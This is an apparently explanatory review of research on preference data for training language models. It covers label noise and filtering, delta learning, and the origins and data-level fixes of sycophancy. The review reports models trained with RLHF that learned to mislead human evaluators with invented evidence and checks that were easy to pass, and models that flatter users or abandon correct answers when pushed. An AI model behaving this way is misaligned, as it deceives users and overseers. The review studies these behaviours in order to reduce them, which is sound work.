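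Gao and colleagues then tried to recover the lost performance. Increasing the KL weight generally did not help, and filtering the data helped with only some kinds of error. They kept a pair only if the large reward model was confident about which answer was better, whether or not the label agreed. When the errors were concentrated among close calls, a confidence threshold of 80% (a reward gap of at least ln(4), or about 1.4) improved the policy at every error rate they tested, even though it removed more than half of the pairs.

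If a labeler's chance of a mistake follows the Bradley–Terry formula, the labeler picks the worse answer 45% of the time when the reward gap between the two answers is 0.2, but only 12% of the time when it is 2. Discarding pairs with small gaps therefore removes many of the mistakes. If instead every label has the same chance of being flipped, the remaining pairs are as noisy as the discarded ones, and filtering only shrinks the dataset. In the experiment, filtering did not help against such errors, and very strict filtering harmed the policy whatever the type of error.

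This filter used the same reward model that defined the ground truth, an advantage no developer has. The scores also measure how highly that model rated the summaries and replies, not whether they were factually correct.

### Removing suspect pairs usually beats flipping them

A developer who doesn't know which labels are correct has to guess which are wrong. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways to make that guess on four public datasets. Some methods used GPT-4o to score both answers, some used reward models, and others used rules about the prompts or answers. Most methods then either removed the suspect pairs or flipped their labels. Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B with SFT and DPO on each resulting dataset and compared each model with one trained on the original data.

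The most consistent method used six public reward models and removed a pair if more than half of them scored the rejected response higher. The table compares removing these pairs with flipping their labels. The scores come from a reward model that was not used in the cleaning.

| Dataset | Original data | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
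| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the suspect pairs raised the score on all four datasets. Flipping their labels lowered it on three, and halved it on PKU-SafeRLHF. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 of the suspect pairs from HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product details. Both answers tended to be generic or made up, so the model would learn little from either label. Some of the other suspect labels were correct, and flipping them introduced new errors.

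The SFT stage may also have contributed. Yeh and Li trained the SFT model to imitate the chosen answers from each version of the data. Flipping a label therefore changed both the answer the model imitated and the answer DPO favored, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

Removal helped less consistently with other models. Removing suspect pairs raised the score for all five base models on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but for only three on UltraFeedback and two on HelpSteer2. The experiments also did not include a control that removed the same number of pairs at random.

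The study's other measure, a win-or-tie rate judged by GPT-4o on 200 prompts, is harder to interpret because it counts ties in favor of the model trained on cleaned data. A method with no effect would therefore usually score above 50%. The two measures sometimes disagreed. When one method removed the 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of UltraFeedback pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the policy's average reward fell each time, but the win-or-tie rate was between 58% and 68%.

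Neither measure checks whether answers are correct. Reward models can share a bias toward confident or well-formatted answers, so using several of them to filter labels may discard correct labels that conflict with that bias. The results are good evidence that cleaning can raise judged quality, but weak evidence about accuracy.

### Relabeling one known problem

Flipping makes more sense when a developer knows what is wrong with a particular group of labels. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method for finding such groups without deciding in advance what to look for.

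They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such data into recognizable features, then describes each pair with about four features out of a possible 32. A language model reads examples and gives each feature a name, such as "refuses user's request". Finally, the researchers estimate how each feature affects the label:

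$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\Delta\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ measures how much more of feature $j$ answer A has than answer B, and $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the feature's effect after allowing for length, $\gamma$ is the effect of length, and $\alpha$ is a constant. (This $\beta_j$ has nothing to do with the KL weight.)

On Arena, refusals had the strongest effect, lowering an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. In the pairs with the highest values for this feature, one answer typically refused a toxic request, the other often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer.

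Movva and colleagues flipped the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the corrected data. The model's accuracy on the safety questions in *RewardBench 2*, where guessing would score 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Its accuracy on the other parts, including math and instruction following, did not change significantly.

It did not make the reward model more accurate in general, nor was it designed to. The researchers had removed math, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers from the data. The voters had chosen the unsafe answers because they preferred them, not through carelessness, and the researchers replaced that preference with a safer one. The reward model still got most of the safety questions wrong, with an accuracy of 46.2%.

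Movva and colleagues did not train a policy, so their experiment can't show whether a policy trained with the corrected reward model would refuse more toxic requests, or whether it would also refuse harmless ones.

### A better judge is not necessarily a better writer

Researchers can test a trained language model as a judge, by asking it which of two answers is better, or as a writer, by checking the answers it writes. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, February 2026) trained language models on corrected preference pairs but tested them only as judges.

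The method searches for biases automatically. A large model rewrites rejected answers to add a known bias while trying to keep wrong answers wrong. When a rewrite misleads the model under study, that model generates an explanation of its choice, and the large model identifies possible new biases in the explanation. The search keeps a new bias if adding it to wrong answers raises the studied model's error rate on a separate test. Examples include a preference for anything new or unusual and a preference for answers that exactly match the source text. The search found 14 to 48 biases in each of seven models.

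Lai and colleagues then used these biases to rewrite rejected answers in UltraFeedback. They trained two models with DPO on either the original or the altered pairs. The table shows how often each model picked the worse answer on RewardBench.

| Model | Before DPO | DPO, original pairs | DPO, altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 14.3% | 20.6% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 21.5% | 23.2% | 20.3% |

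Training on the original pairs made both models worse judges, while training on the altered pairs made them only about one point better than before training. Most of the difference between the two versions therefore came from avoiding the harm done by the original pairs. On safety questions, the models trained on altered pairs were still worse than before training. Mistral's error rate rose from 13.6% to 20.2%, and Llama's from 13.5% to 15.4%.

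The "original" data in this experiment was a cleaned release of UltraFeedback from Argilla, so the dataset still made these models worse judges even with its scoring repaired. The test also somewhat favors the altered pairs, because the researchers had used RewardBench to discover the biases.

These results do not show whether the models' own answers became more accurate. A model can judge two solutions to a math problem just by noticing which one has the error, but it must produce a correct solution to answer the problem itself. It could therefore become better at noticing errors without making fewer of its own. Testing whether the answers improved would require giving both versions questions with checkable answers and comparing their scores.

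### The contrast within a pair can matter more than its quality

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran tests of that kind in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They proposed that a model can learn from two poor answers if one is better than the other, because preference training teaches the difference between them.

The researchers first demonstrated this by counting sections with bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. When they trained it with SFT to imitate answers with three sections, the average fell to 4.4. When they used DPO to make it prefer three sections over two, the average rose to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs in which both answers had three sections barely changed it. Preferring three sections over two had taught the model to write more sections,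 but apparently not to stop at three.

Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to general ability. Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, had learned from preference pairs in which strong models wrote the answers and GPT-4o scored them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues started from Tulu 3's SFT model and replaced those pairs with answers from two small models, always marking the Qwen 2.5 3B answer as chosen and the Qwen 2.5 1.5B answer as rejected.

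| Test | Before DPO | Tulu 3 pairs | Small-model pairs | Same pairs, GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 tests | 57.2 | 63.0 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 66.1 | 69.8 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| PopQA (facts) | 29.6 | 30.3 | 31.7 | 31.5 |
| MATH | 31.2 | 42.6 | 42.6 | 40.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 57.7 | 62.4 |

The small-model pairs worked as well as the expensive ones, and the policy improved on tests of both math and knowledge. The 0.4-point lead means little, because the team tuned the settings for its own data but compared the result with the official Tulu 3 DPO checkpoint, which it did not retrain. On some tests, the trained policy also outscored the models that had written its data. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 15.7 on PopQA, about half the policy's score before training, yet the policy's score rose. The math gain is less surprising, because Qwen 2.5 3B was already much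 better than the policy at MATH problems.

The last column is the most direct test of whether better labels make a policy more accurate. GPT-4o relabeled the small-model pairs and disagreed with the size rule on about a fifth of them. The new labels barely changed the average score, raising TruthfulQA and lowering MATH. GPT-4o makes mistakes too, so the new labels were not necessarily correct. But if they were better overall, the result fits Gao and colleagues' finding that moderate label noise does limited harm when most labels are correct.

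Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified mathematical model. They represent each model as an arrow of length 1, and the correct answer to every question as another arrow, $\theta^*$. The closer a model's arrow points to $\theta^*$, the more accurate the model. If $\theta_c$ wrote the chosen answers and $\theta_r$ the rejected ones, training pushes the policy along the difference between them. The part of that push that points toward the truth is

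$$(\theta_c - \theta_r)\cdot\theta^* = \cos(\theta_c, \theta^*) - \cos(\theta_r, \theta^*)$$

The push toward the truth is positive whenever the first model is more accurate than the second. If the two cosines are 0.5 and 0.3, the push is 0.2, even for a policy that already has a cosine of 0.8. Imitating the better model would pull that policy down toward 0.5. The training signal also contains the two models' mistakes. Geng and colleagues prove that with enough dimensions these mistakes are usually almost unrelated to the policy's, so the policy improves if training stops before it absorbs too many of the two models' mistakes.

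To test how the size of the contrast affects training, the researchers trained policies on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Accuracy rose with the average difference in quality up to about half a point on a five-point scale, then leveled off. Even with a positive difference, pairing the largest model (72 billion parameters) with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the policy worse than before training. In those runs, both answers became less probable, and the researchers suspect that DPO was suppressing good answers that the policy should have learned from.

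Ettinger and colleagues also found, while building Olmo 3, that using better models to write the answers did not by itself improve the trained model. If the rejected answers improve along with the chosen ones, the contrast between them may not grow, which is a good reason to have a large model write the chosen answers and a very small one write the rejected answers. Training on this contrast can also give the model unintended habits, including sycophancy.

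Replacing the rejected answers may improve accuracy more than correcting the labels would. The best evidence comes from pairs of answers by two models, one of which was better at most tasks. That evidence may not apply to pairs in which the wrong answer is more convincing.

### When evaluators approve wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied what happens when people cannot easily tell whether an answer is correct. They used RLHF to train models on two hard tasks: answering questions about long passages and writing programs. They then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct, and compared those decisions with the known solutions.

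People approved more of the models' answers after training, but the answers were not correct more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. Some models learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and others wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the simple checks people tried.

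This problem can exist even when the overall error rate is low. Suppose that 80% of pairs are easy and have the wrong label 5% of the time. The other 20% pair a persuasive wrong answer with a plainer correct one, and evaluators prefer the wrong one 60% of the time. Overall, 16% of the labels are wrong, a level at which Gao and colleagues found limited harm. But on the hard questions, the labels favor the wrong answer by 60 to 40, the same split that led to a 98% habit in the earlier example about length.

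Collecting more labels from the same evaluators would preserve the 60–40 split. A filter that discards close calls may keep these pairs, because a reward model trained on such labels could be confident in the wrong answer. Flipping labels at random or removing easy pairs would not help either. A correction has to add information the evaluators lacked, such as a reference answer, more thorough program tests, or an expert with enough time to check the work. This information would help most on the hard pairs, so a developer with a limited budget should spend it there.

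Even with accurate labels, the policy may learn during reinforcement learning to make a kind of persuasive mistake that no labeled pair contains. The developer would then need to check answers from the partly trained policy and add them to the data, or replace the reward model with a direct check wherever the task allows one.

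## Is preference data where sycophancy comes from?

Making preference data neutral about agreement can remove only the sycophancy that the data was adding. Any sycophancy the model learned in pretraining or SFT stays, unless the new data favors answers that correct the user. The likely benefit of a fix therefore depends on where the behavior comes from. A November 2026 study found most of the behavior already in place before preference training began, whereas the usual explanation is that it comes from people preferring answers that agree with them.

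### Raters and reward models sometimes choose flattery

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made the best-known case that preference data contribute to sycophancy. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user expressed doubt about its answer. All five had learned from human feedback, so the researchers examined what such feedback rewards.

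"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. A statistical model then used these features to predict which answer people had preferred. It was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though not always the best. People also tended to prefer more truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

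In another test, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write a persuasive reply agreeing with each one, keeping the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored these sycophantic replies above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers with no internet access also chose the correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Many probably could not tell which reply was right, in which case more careful labeling would help more than a warning about flattery. A wish to hear their own views confirmed is a less obvious explanation, because they were judging replies to someone else.

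The effect on trained models was mixed. When the Claude 2 reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude, two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured became less common. During Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, two kinds became more common: praising work because the user liked it, and repeating the user's mistakes. But the model was already sycophantic before that stage, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute too.

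### How often agreement wins in human data

Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, so in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had an AI grader record both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They used this method on three sets of human preferences: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, votes from Arena, and Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries. The last column below leaves out ties.

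| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

In the simplified example used earlier for length, with a KL weight of 0.1, a 59% preference for the more agreeable answer is enough to train a model that gives it 97% of the time. Much of this preference is harmless, though. On valid factual claims, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one about 14 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable, in both HH-RLHF and Arena. The datasets differ most when the user is wrong. On invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the same gap was 23.4 points in Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

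A reward model can learn from harmless pairs to reward agreement, and then also reward agreement with false claims. Balancing agreement across the whole dataset would be a poor remedy because it would also penalize agreement with users who are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest balancing it separately within groups of pairs, such as those with invalid claims.

The researchers did not train a model on these labels, but they tested how an AI judge's instructions affect a policy. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, Claude wrote one set of grading criteria that favored the value and another that favored its opposite. The criteria favoring supportiveness, for example, rewarded answers that validated the user's views. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO under each set. After 1,000 steps, the policies wrongly agreed 39.9% of the time when the criteria favored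 the values and 36.9% when they favored the opposites, compared with 37.9% for a neutral judge.

The difference had the same direction for all 20 values, and it was still growing when training stopped. But the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 randomly chosen values, the direction varied. The experiment shows that a judge's criteria can change how sycophantic a policy is, but the effect was small. Even criteria that favored the opposite values left the sycophancy rate within about a point of the rate with the neutral judge.

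### When preference training makes a model more sycophantic

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives an exact condition for preference training to make the problem worse. Sycophancy increases when agreeing answers are over-represented among the starting model's high-reward answers. Suppose a user has stated or implied a false belief, and let $A$ be 1 if an answer agrees with it and 0 otherwise. In the notation used earlier, where $\beta$ is the KL weight, the ideal policy's rate of agreement changes by

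$$P_{\pi^*}(A=1) - p \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]} \;=\; \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the starting model's answers that agree. $\mathrm{Cov}$ is the covariance, which is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger values of $e^{r/\beta}$. The average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is $m_1$ among agreeing answers and $m_0$ among the others, so agreement increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

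Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time and every agreeing answer earns 0.2 more reward than every other answer. Training with a KL weight of 0.1 then raises agreement to 76%. If the starting model agreed only 1% of the time, the same reward gap would raise agreement to 7%. For the first model, agreement stays at 30% if a fix removes the gap, and falls to 5% if corrections earn 0.2 more.

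When training optimizes the reward only weakly, the condition reduces to comparing the two groups' average rewards. Under stronger training, a few very high rewards can reverse the result. Suppose a model agrees half the time and always gets a reward of 1 for agreeing. Nine-tenths of its corrections get 0, and the other tenth are excellent and get 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.3, and training with a KL weight of 2 raises the agreement rate to 55%. Stronger training, with a KL weight of 0.5, lowers the rate to 15% instead, because the model learns to write the excellent corrections.

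In the preference data, the reward gap can come only from pairs with one agreeing answer and one correcting answer. If the labels fit the Bradley–Terry model, the average gap equals the average log-odds with which labelers choose agreement in those pairs. A simple count of wins, like the one in the table above, can give the wrong sign for this gap. For example, suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so obviously wrong that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its average reward is slightly lower than that of correction.

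One possible reason labelers favor agreement is that they share the user's misconception. The paper therefore predicts that models will be more sycophantic if the people who write the prompts also label the answers, but it does not test this.

### What happened with real reward models

To measure how common a harmful reward gap is, the researchers used trivia and other factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, then scored them all with three public reward models trained on human preferences. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward.

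The results of best-of-n selection matched the theory's prediction. As the number of candidates grew, the answers selected from a separate SFT model became more sycophantic on questions where the reward favored agreement and less sycophantic on the others. A version of that model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall.

The reward models favored corrections on most questions, so the total effect depends on which kind of question is more common in use. The researchers also did not control for tone or length, which may have differed between the two sets of answers. The experiment supports the link from reward to behavior, but because it did not vary the preference data, the link from labels to reward rests mostly on the mathematics.

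The paper's proposed remedy keeps the pairs and changes the reward used in training. On prompts containing a false belief, it subtracts a penalty from agreeing answers:

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda(x)\,A(x,y), \qquad \lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the first example, the penalty is 0.2, which cancels the reward gap and brings agreement back down from 76% to 30%. Of all the policies that agree with the user no more than the starting model does, this penalty produces the one closest to the ordinarily trained policy, so it is less likely to undo other benefits of preference training. A developer could also use one fixed penalty for all such prompts, which is easier but guarantees only that agreement does not rise on average.

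The researchers have not tested the correction in training. It needs a detector for agreement, and a model trained against that detector could learn to agree in ways it misses, for instance by leaving out facts that contradict the user. The correction also only holds sycophancy at the starting model's level, so a model that starts out highly sycophantic will stay that way.

### Models that were sycophantic before preference training

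Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested how sycophantic models are at each stage. They used SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, open models with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They ran three benchmarks on every copy, with AI judges marking the answers:

- *SycEval* covers factual questions. The researchers took 500 math and 500 medical questions and objected to the model's correct answers, sometimes citing an invented paper. The score is the share of these challenges after which the model switched to a wrong answer.
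- The *Perez* benchmark covers opinions. Users describe themselves and their views, then ask which side the model takes on a question about politics, philosophy or language research. The score is the share of answers that side with the user, so 50% is neutral.
- *ELEPHANT* covers personal advice, including replies to Reddit users whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. The score averages how often the model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's assumptions.

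| Benchmark | Model | Before SFT | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tulu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tulu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
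| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tulu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the SFT model's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four, and left one unchanged. The average change across all nine was an increase of 0.3 points. The largest increases on ELEPHANT came before preference training. Olmo 3's largest increase on the Perez benchmark, 11.7 points, came after it, during reinforcement learning.

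Three of the four increases were in Olmo 3, which is consistent with the marked rise that another team found in the same model during DPO. The measured size of the rise depends on the test.

### Reasons not to dismiss preference data

The 92% figure understates the effect of preference training in some cases. On the Perez benchmark, a model with no tendency to agree would score 50%. After preference training, Tulu 3 scored 42.0 points above that level, and 7.2 of those points came from the preference training. By this measure, the SFT model already had 83% of the excess over 50%.

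Preference training also changed several kinds of sycophancy substantially, even where the average ELEPHANT score barely moved. Olmo 3 became 13.6 points more likely to validate Reddit users whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. Its indirectness on those posts, which the average leaves out, rose by 18 points, and Tulu 3's rose by about 16. Other measures improved. Olmo 3 accepted these users' framing 17 points less often, and SmolLM3, when asked for a one-word verdict, cleared 54% of them of blame, down from 82%.

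Yang and colleagues also compared a model's internal activity when it agreed with a user and when it disagreed, and took the difference as a direction representing sycophancy. They then measured how strongly each training dataset activated that direction. SFT and preference data scored about equally overall, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT data.

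This comparison is weak evidence about preference training, because DPO learns from the difference between two answers. In these datasets, the chosen answers leaned more sycophantic than the rejected ones in all three model families. The measure is also doubtful. Olmo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of math word problems about people such as a farmer named Mr. Johnson, so the direction may partly measure a friendly or personal style.

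Much of the SFT data was also written by advanced AI models that had themselves been through preference training. The small models may therefore have learned sycophancy by imitating models that got it from their own preference data. Changing the small models' preference pairs would not remove sycophancy learned this way, but human preferences could still be its original source. The researchers cannot trace this influence because the developers of the advanced models do not publish their training data. As a rough check, the researchers scored 1,000 pairs of human-written Reddit replies, and the preferred reply scored as more sycophantic in about 52% of them.

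The three models are small, and AI models wrote or judged many of their preference pairs. A company that trains a large model on its own users' votes could get a different result. OpenAI, for instance, withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model flattered users, and it partly blamed short-term user feedback. Yang and colleagues measured when sycophancy appeared, but they did not retrain any model with different data, so they can only infer which data caused it.

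### How much could a data fix remove?

If Yang and colleagues are right, making the pairs neutral would do little to reduce sycophancy. In the four cases where preference training raised sycophancy, a fix that kept the model at its SFT score would have removed between 3% and 8% of the score after preference training. Measured from the neutral point on the Perez benchmark, the share is 7% for Olmo 3 and 17% for Tulu 3. In the four cases where preference training lowered sycophancy, the same fix would have left the model more sycophantic. For comparison, Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 finished models just by putting a short profile of the user before the question.

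If preference data are a major cause, the share could be much larger, but nobody has measured it in a matched comparison. In the 30% example, neutral rewards prevent the rise to 76%, which cuts the final rate by about 60%. That figure follows from the assumed reward gap and is not an estimate for any real model.

An experiment by Sharma and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a better reward could reduce sycophancy in an extreme case. They instructed a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 replies to each misconception and had a reward model choose one. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model chose a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. A perfect judge that always preferred truthful replies would still have chosen a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, presumably because none of the replies was truthful. Correcting the reward therefore removed about two-thirds of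 the sycophancy, and the rest came from the model that wrote the replies. A model without the instruction to be sycophantic would write truthful replies more often, but no real dataset would produce a perfect judge.

A developer can estimate which case applies by testing the SFT model before preference training. If the model is already sycophantic, neutral pairs will not be enough, and the developer will need pairs that rank corrections above agreement with false claims. Such pairs can reduce sycophancy even if it came from an earlier stage, as in the example where agreement falls from 30% to 5%.

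## Which changes to preference data have made models less sycophantic?

Changing which models write the answers in preference data has made a trained model less sycophantic, with little loss of factual accuracy. Adding preference pairs that reward standing firm has also reduced sycophancy in some models, though those models often became worse at accepting good evidence. Attempts to find and remove the pairs that cause sycophancy have mostly failed.

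### Sycophancy from pairs that look neutral

The most detailed evidence comes from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (August 2026), in which Blank, Ying and colleagues retrained Olmo 3 on many versions of its preference data. In their test, the model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, and the user then objects with a remark such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The score is the share of correct answers the model changes to wrong ones, averaged over 11 objections, none of which names another answer. All 49 models in the study got the 1,000 questions right at first, so differences in knowledge should have little effect on the score.

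Olmo 3 7B gave up 12.5% of its correct answers after SFT and 31.6% after DPO, and the rate stayed at about that level through reinforcement learning.

About half of the DPO data consists of large-versus-small pairs, with Qwen3 32B's answer chosen over Qwen3 0.6B's. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models. Blank and colleagues trained a separate model on each half. The judged pairs alone produced a rate of 21.1%. The large-versus-small pairs alone produced 38.1%, more than the full mixture. (The paper's main text gives this figure as 35%.)

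Neither the chosen nor the rejected answers look sycophantic. Claude Sonnet 5 rated every pair without knowing which answer had been chosen, and found agreement with the user in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one of the two answers endorsed a claim by the user, that answer was the chosen one 87.3% of the time if the claim was true and 10.6% of the time if it was false, so by this measure the data rewards the right behavior. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and a keyword search followed by an AI check found 11 in which a user corrects a fact. In none of those 11 does a model give in to a false objection.

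The way the developers labeled the pairs offers a possible explanation. When one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the label only records who wrote what. Take a pair with answers $a$ and $b$. Let $p_C(y)$ be the probability that the first model writes answer $y$, and $p_R(y)$ the probability that the second one does. The probability that $a$ is the chosen answer is then

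$$P(a \text{ chosen}) = \frac{p_C(a)\,p_R(b)}{p_C(a)\,p_R(b) + p_C(b)\,p_R(a)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_C(a)}{p_R(a)} - \log\frac{p_C(b)}{p_R(b)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward of $\log\,(p_C(y)/p_R(y))$. DPO therefore rewards whatever the first model is more likely to write than the second, including habits unrelated to quality.

Under pushback, Qwen3 32B gives up 13.6% of its correct answers and Qwen3 0.6B gives up 0.6%. If the same reward applied to replies to pushback, the ideal policy at a KL weight of 1 would multiply the odds of giving in by (0.136/0.864)/(0.006/0.994), or about 26. A model that initially gave up 12.5% of its correct answers would end at 79%, or at 0.5% if the developer swapped the chosen and rejected answers. The real models ended at 38% and 0.6%, respectively. The formula correctly predicts the direction of both changes, but the KL weight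 is arbitrary, so the close match between 0.5% and 0.6% is little evidence that the formula can predict the size of a change.

Hardly any of the pairs contain pushback, so the model must be carrying over something it learned from ordinary answers. The formula doesn't explain what that is. Other researchers have seen models pick up another model's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits, which they call subliminal learning. Blank and colleagues show that sycophancy transfers in a similar way, but they don't show which features of the answers carry it.

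The experiments confirmed that the contrast between the two answers matters. Using SFT to make the model imitate only the chosen answers raised its rate to just 21.3%. Six other methods that contrast chosen with rejected answers, including SimPO, all produced rates above DPO's 31.6%, so switching from DPO to one of them would not have solved the problem.

### Changing who writes the answers

Blank and colleagues then had nine models from three families answer the prompts from the large-versus-small half, and trained 15 new models on different pairings. The starting model, prompts and DPO settings stayed the same, so the comparisons are matched. The table shows some of the results. The first two columns show how often the models that wrote the answers gave in to the 11 plain objections themselves. The fourth column uses six other objections that name a wrong option, such as "But isn't the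 answer B?"

| Chosen answers from | Rejected answers from | Trained model gives in | Gives in when user names a wrong answer | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | – | 12.5% | 97.5% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% | 98.7% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | 24.5% | 98.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 15.8% | 98.1% | 56.7% |
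| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 3B (26.3%) | 13.8% | 95.1% | 56.8% |
| Olmo 2 32B (27.1%) | Olmo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% | 96.8% | 57.6% |
| Olmo 2 7B (46.4%) | Olmo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% | 98.1% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | 0.6% | 81.7% | 39.3% |

The trained model's sycophancy rate depended more on how the writers of the chosen and rejected answers compared than on how sycophantic the chosen writer was. Llama 3.1 8B gives in about three times as often as Qwen3 32B, but using its answers as the chosen ones produced a much less sycophantic model, because the model that wrote the rejected answers was also sycophantic. Across the 15 pairings, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

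The bottom row, where the researchers swapped the labels on the original pairs, has the lowest rate but is not a usable fix. The swap taught Olmo 3 to prefer a very weak model's answers, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 57.7% to 39.3%. About a fifth of its replies hit the length limit or otherwise gave no readable choice, which explains part of the drop, but only about half of the readable replies were right. The model still gave in 82% of the time when the user named a wrong answer, so it had not become generally resistant to pressure.

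Pairing responses from similar models is more promising. Using Olmo 2 32B and 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and 3.2 3B, or Qwen3 32B and 14B lowered the sycophancy rate from 38.1% to between 11.9% and 15.8%, and MMLU accuracy stayed within about a point. The model's rate before DPO was 12.5%, so the fix removed most or all of the sycophancy that DPO had been adding, but not what was there before.

MMLU accuracy is a weak test of whether the change harmed other abilities, because DPO barely raised it to begin with. Large-versus-small pairs are meant to improve chat, math and other skills, and Geng and colleagues found that these gains depend on a clear difference in quality between the two models that write the responses. A developer who picks similar models to avoid sycophancy could lose much of the benefit of preference training, and Blank and colleagues did not test for that.

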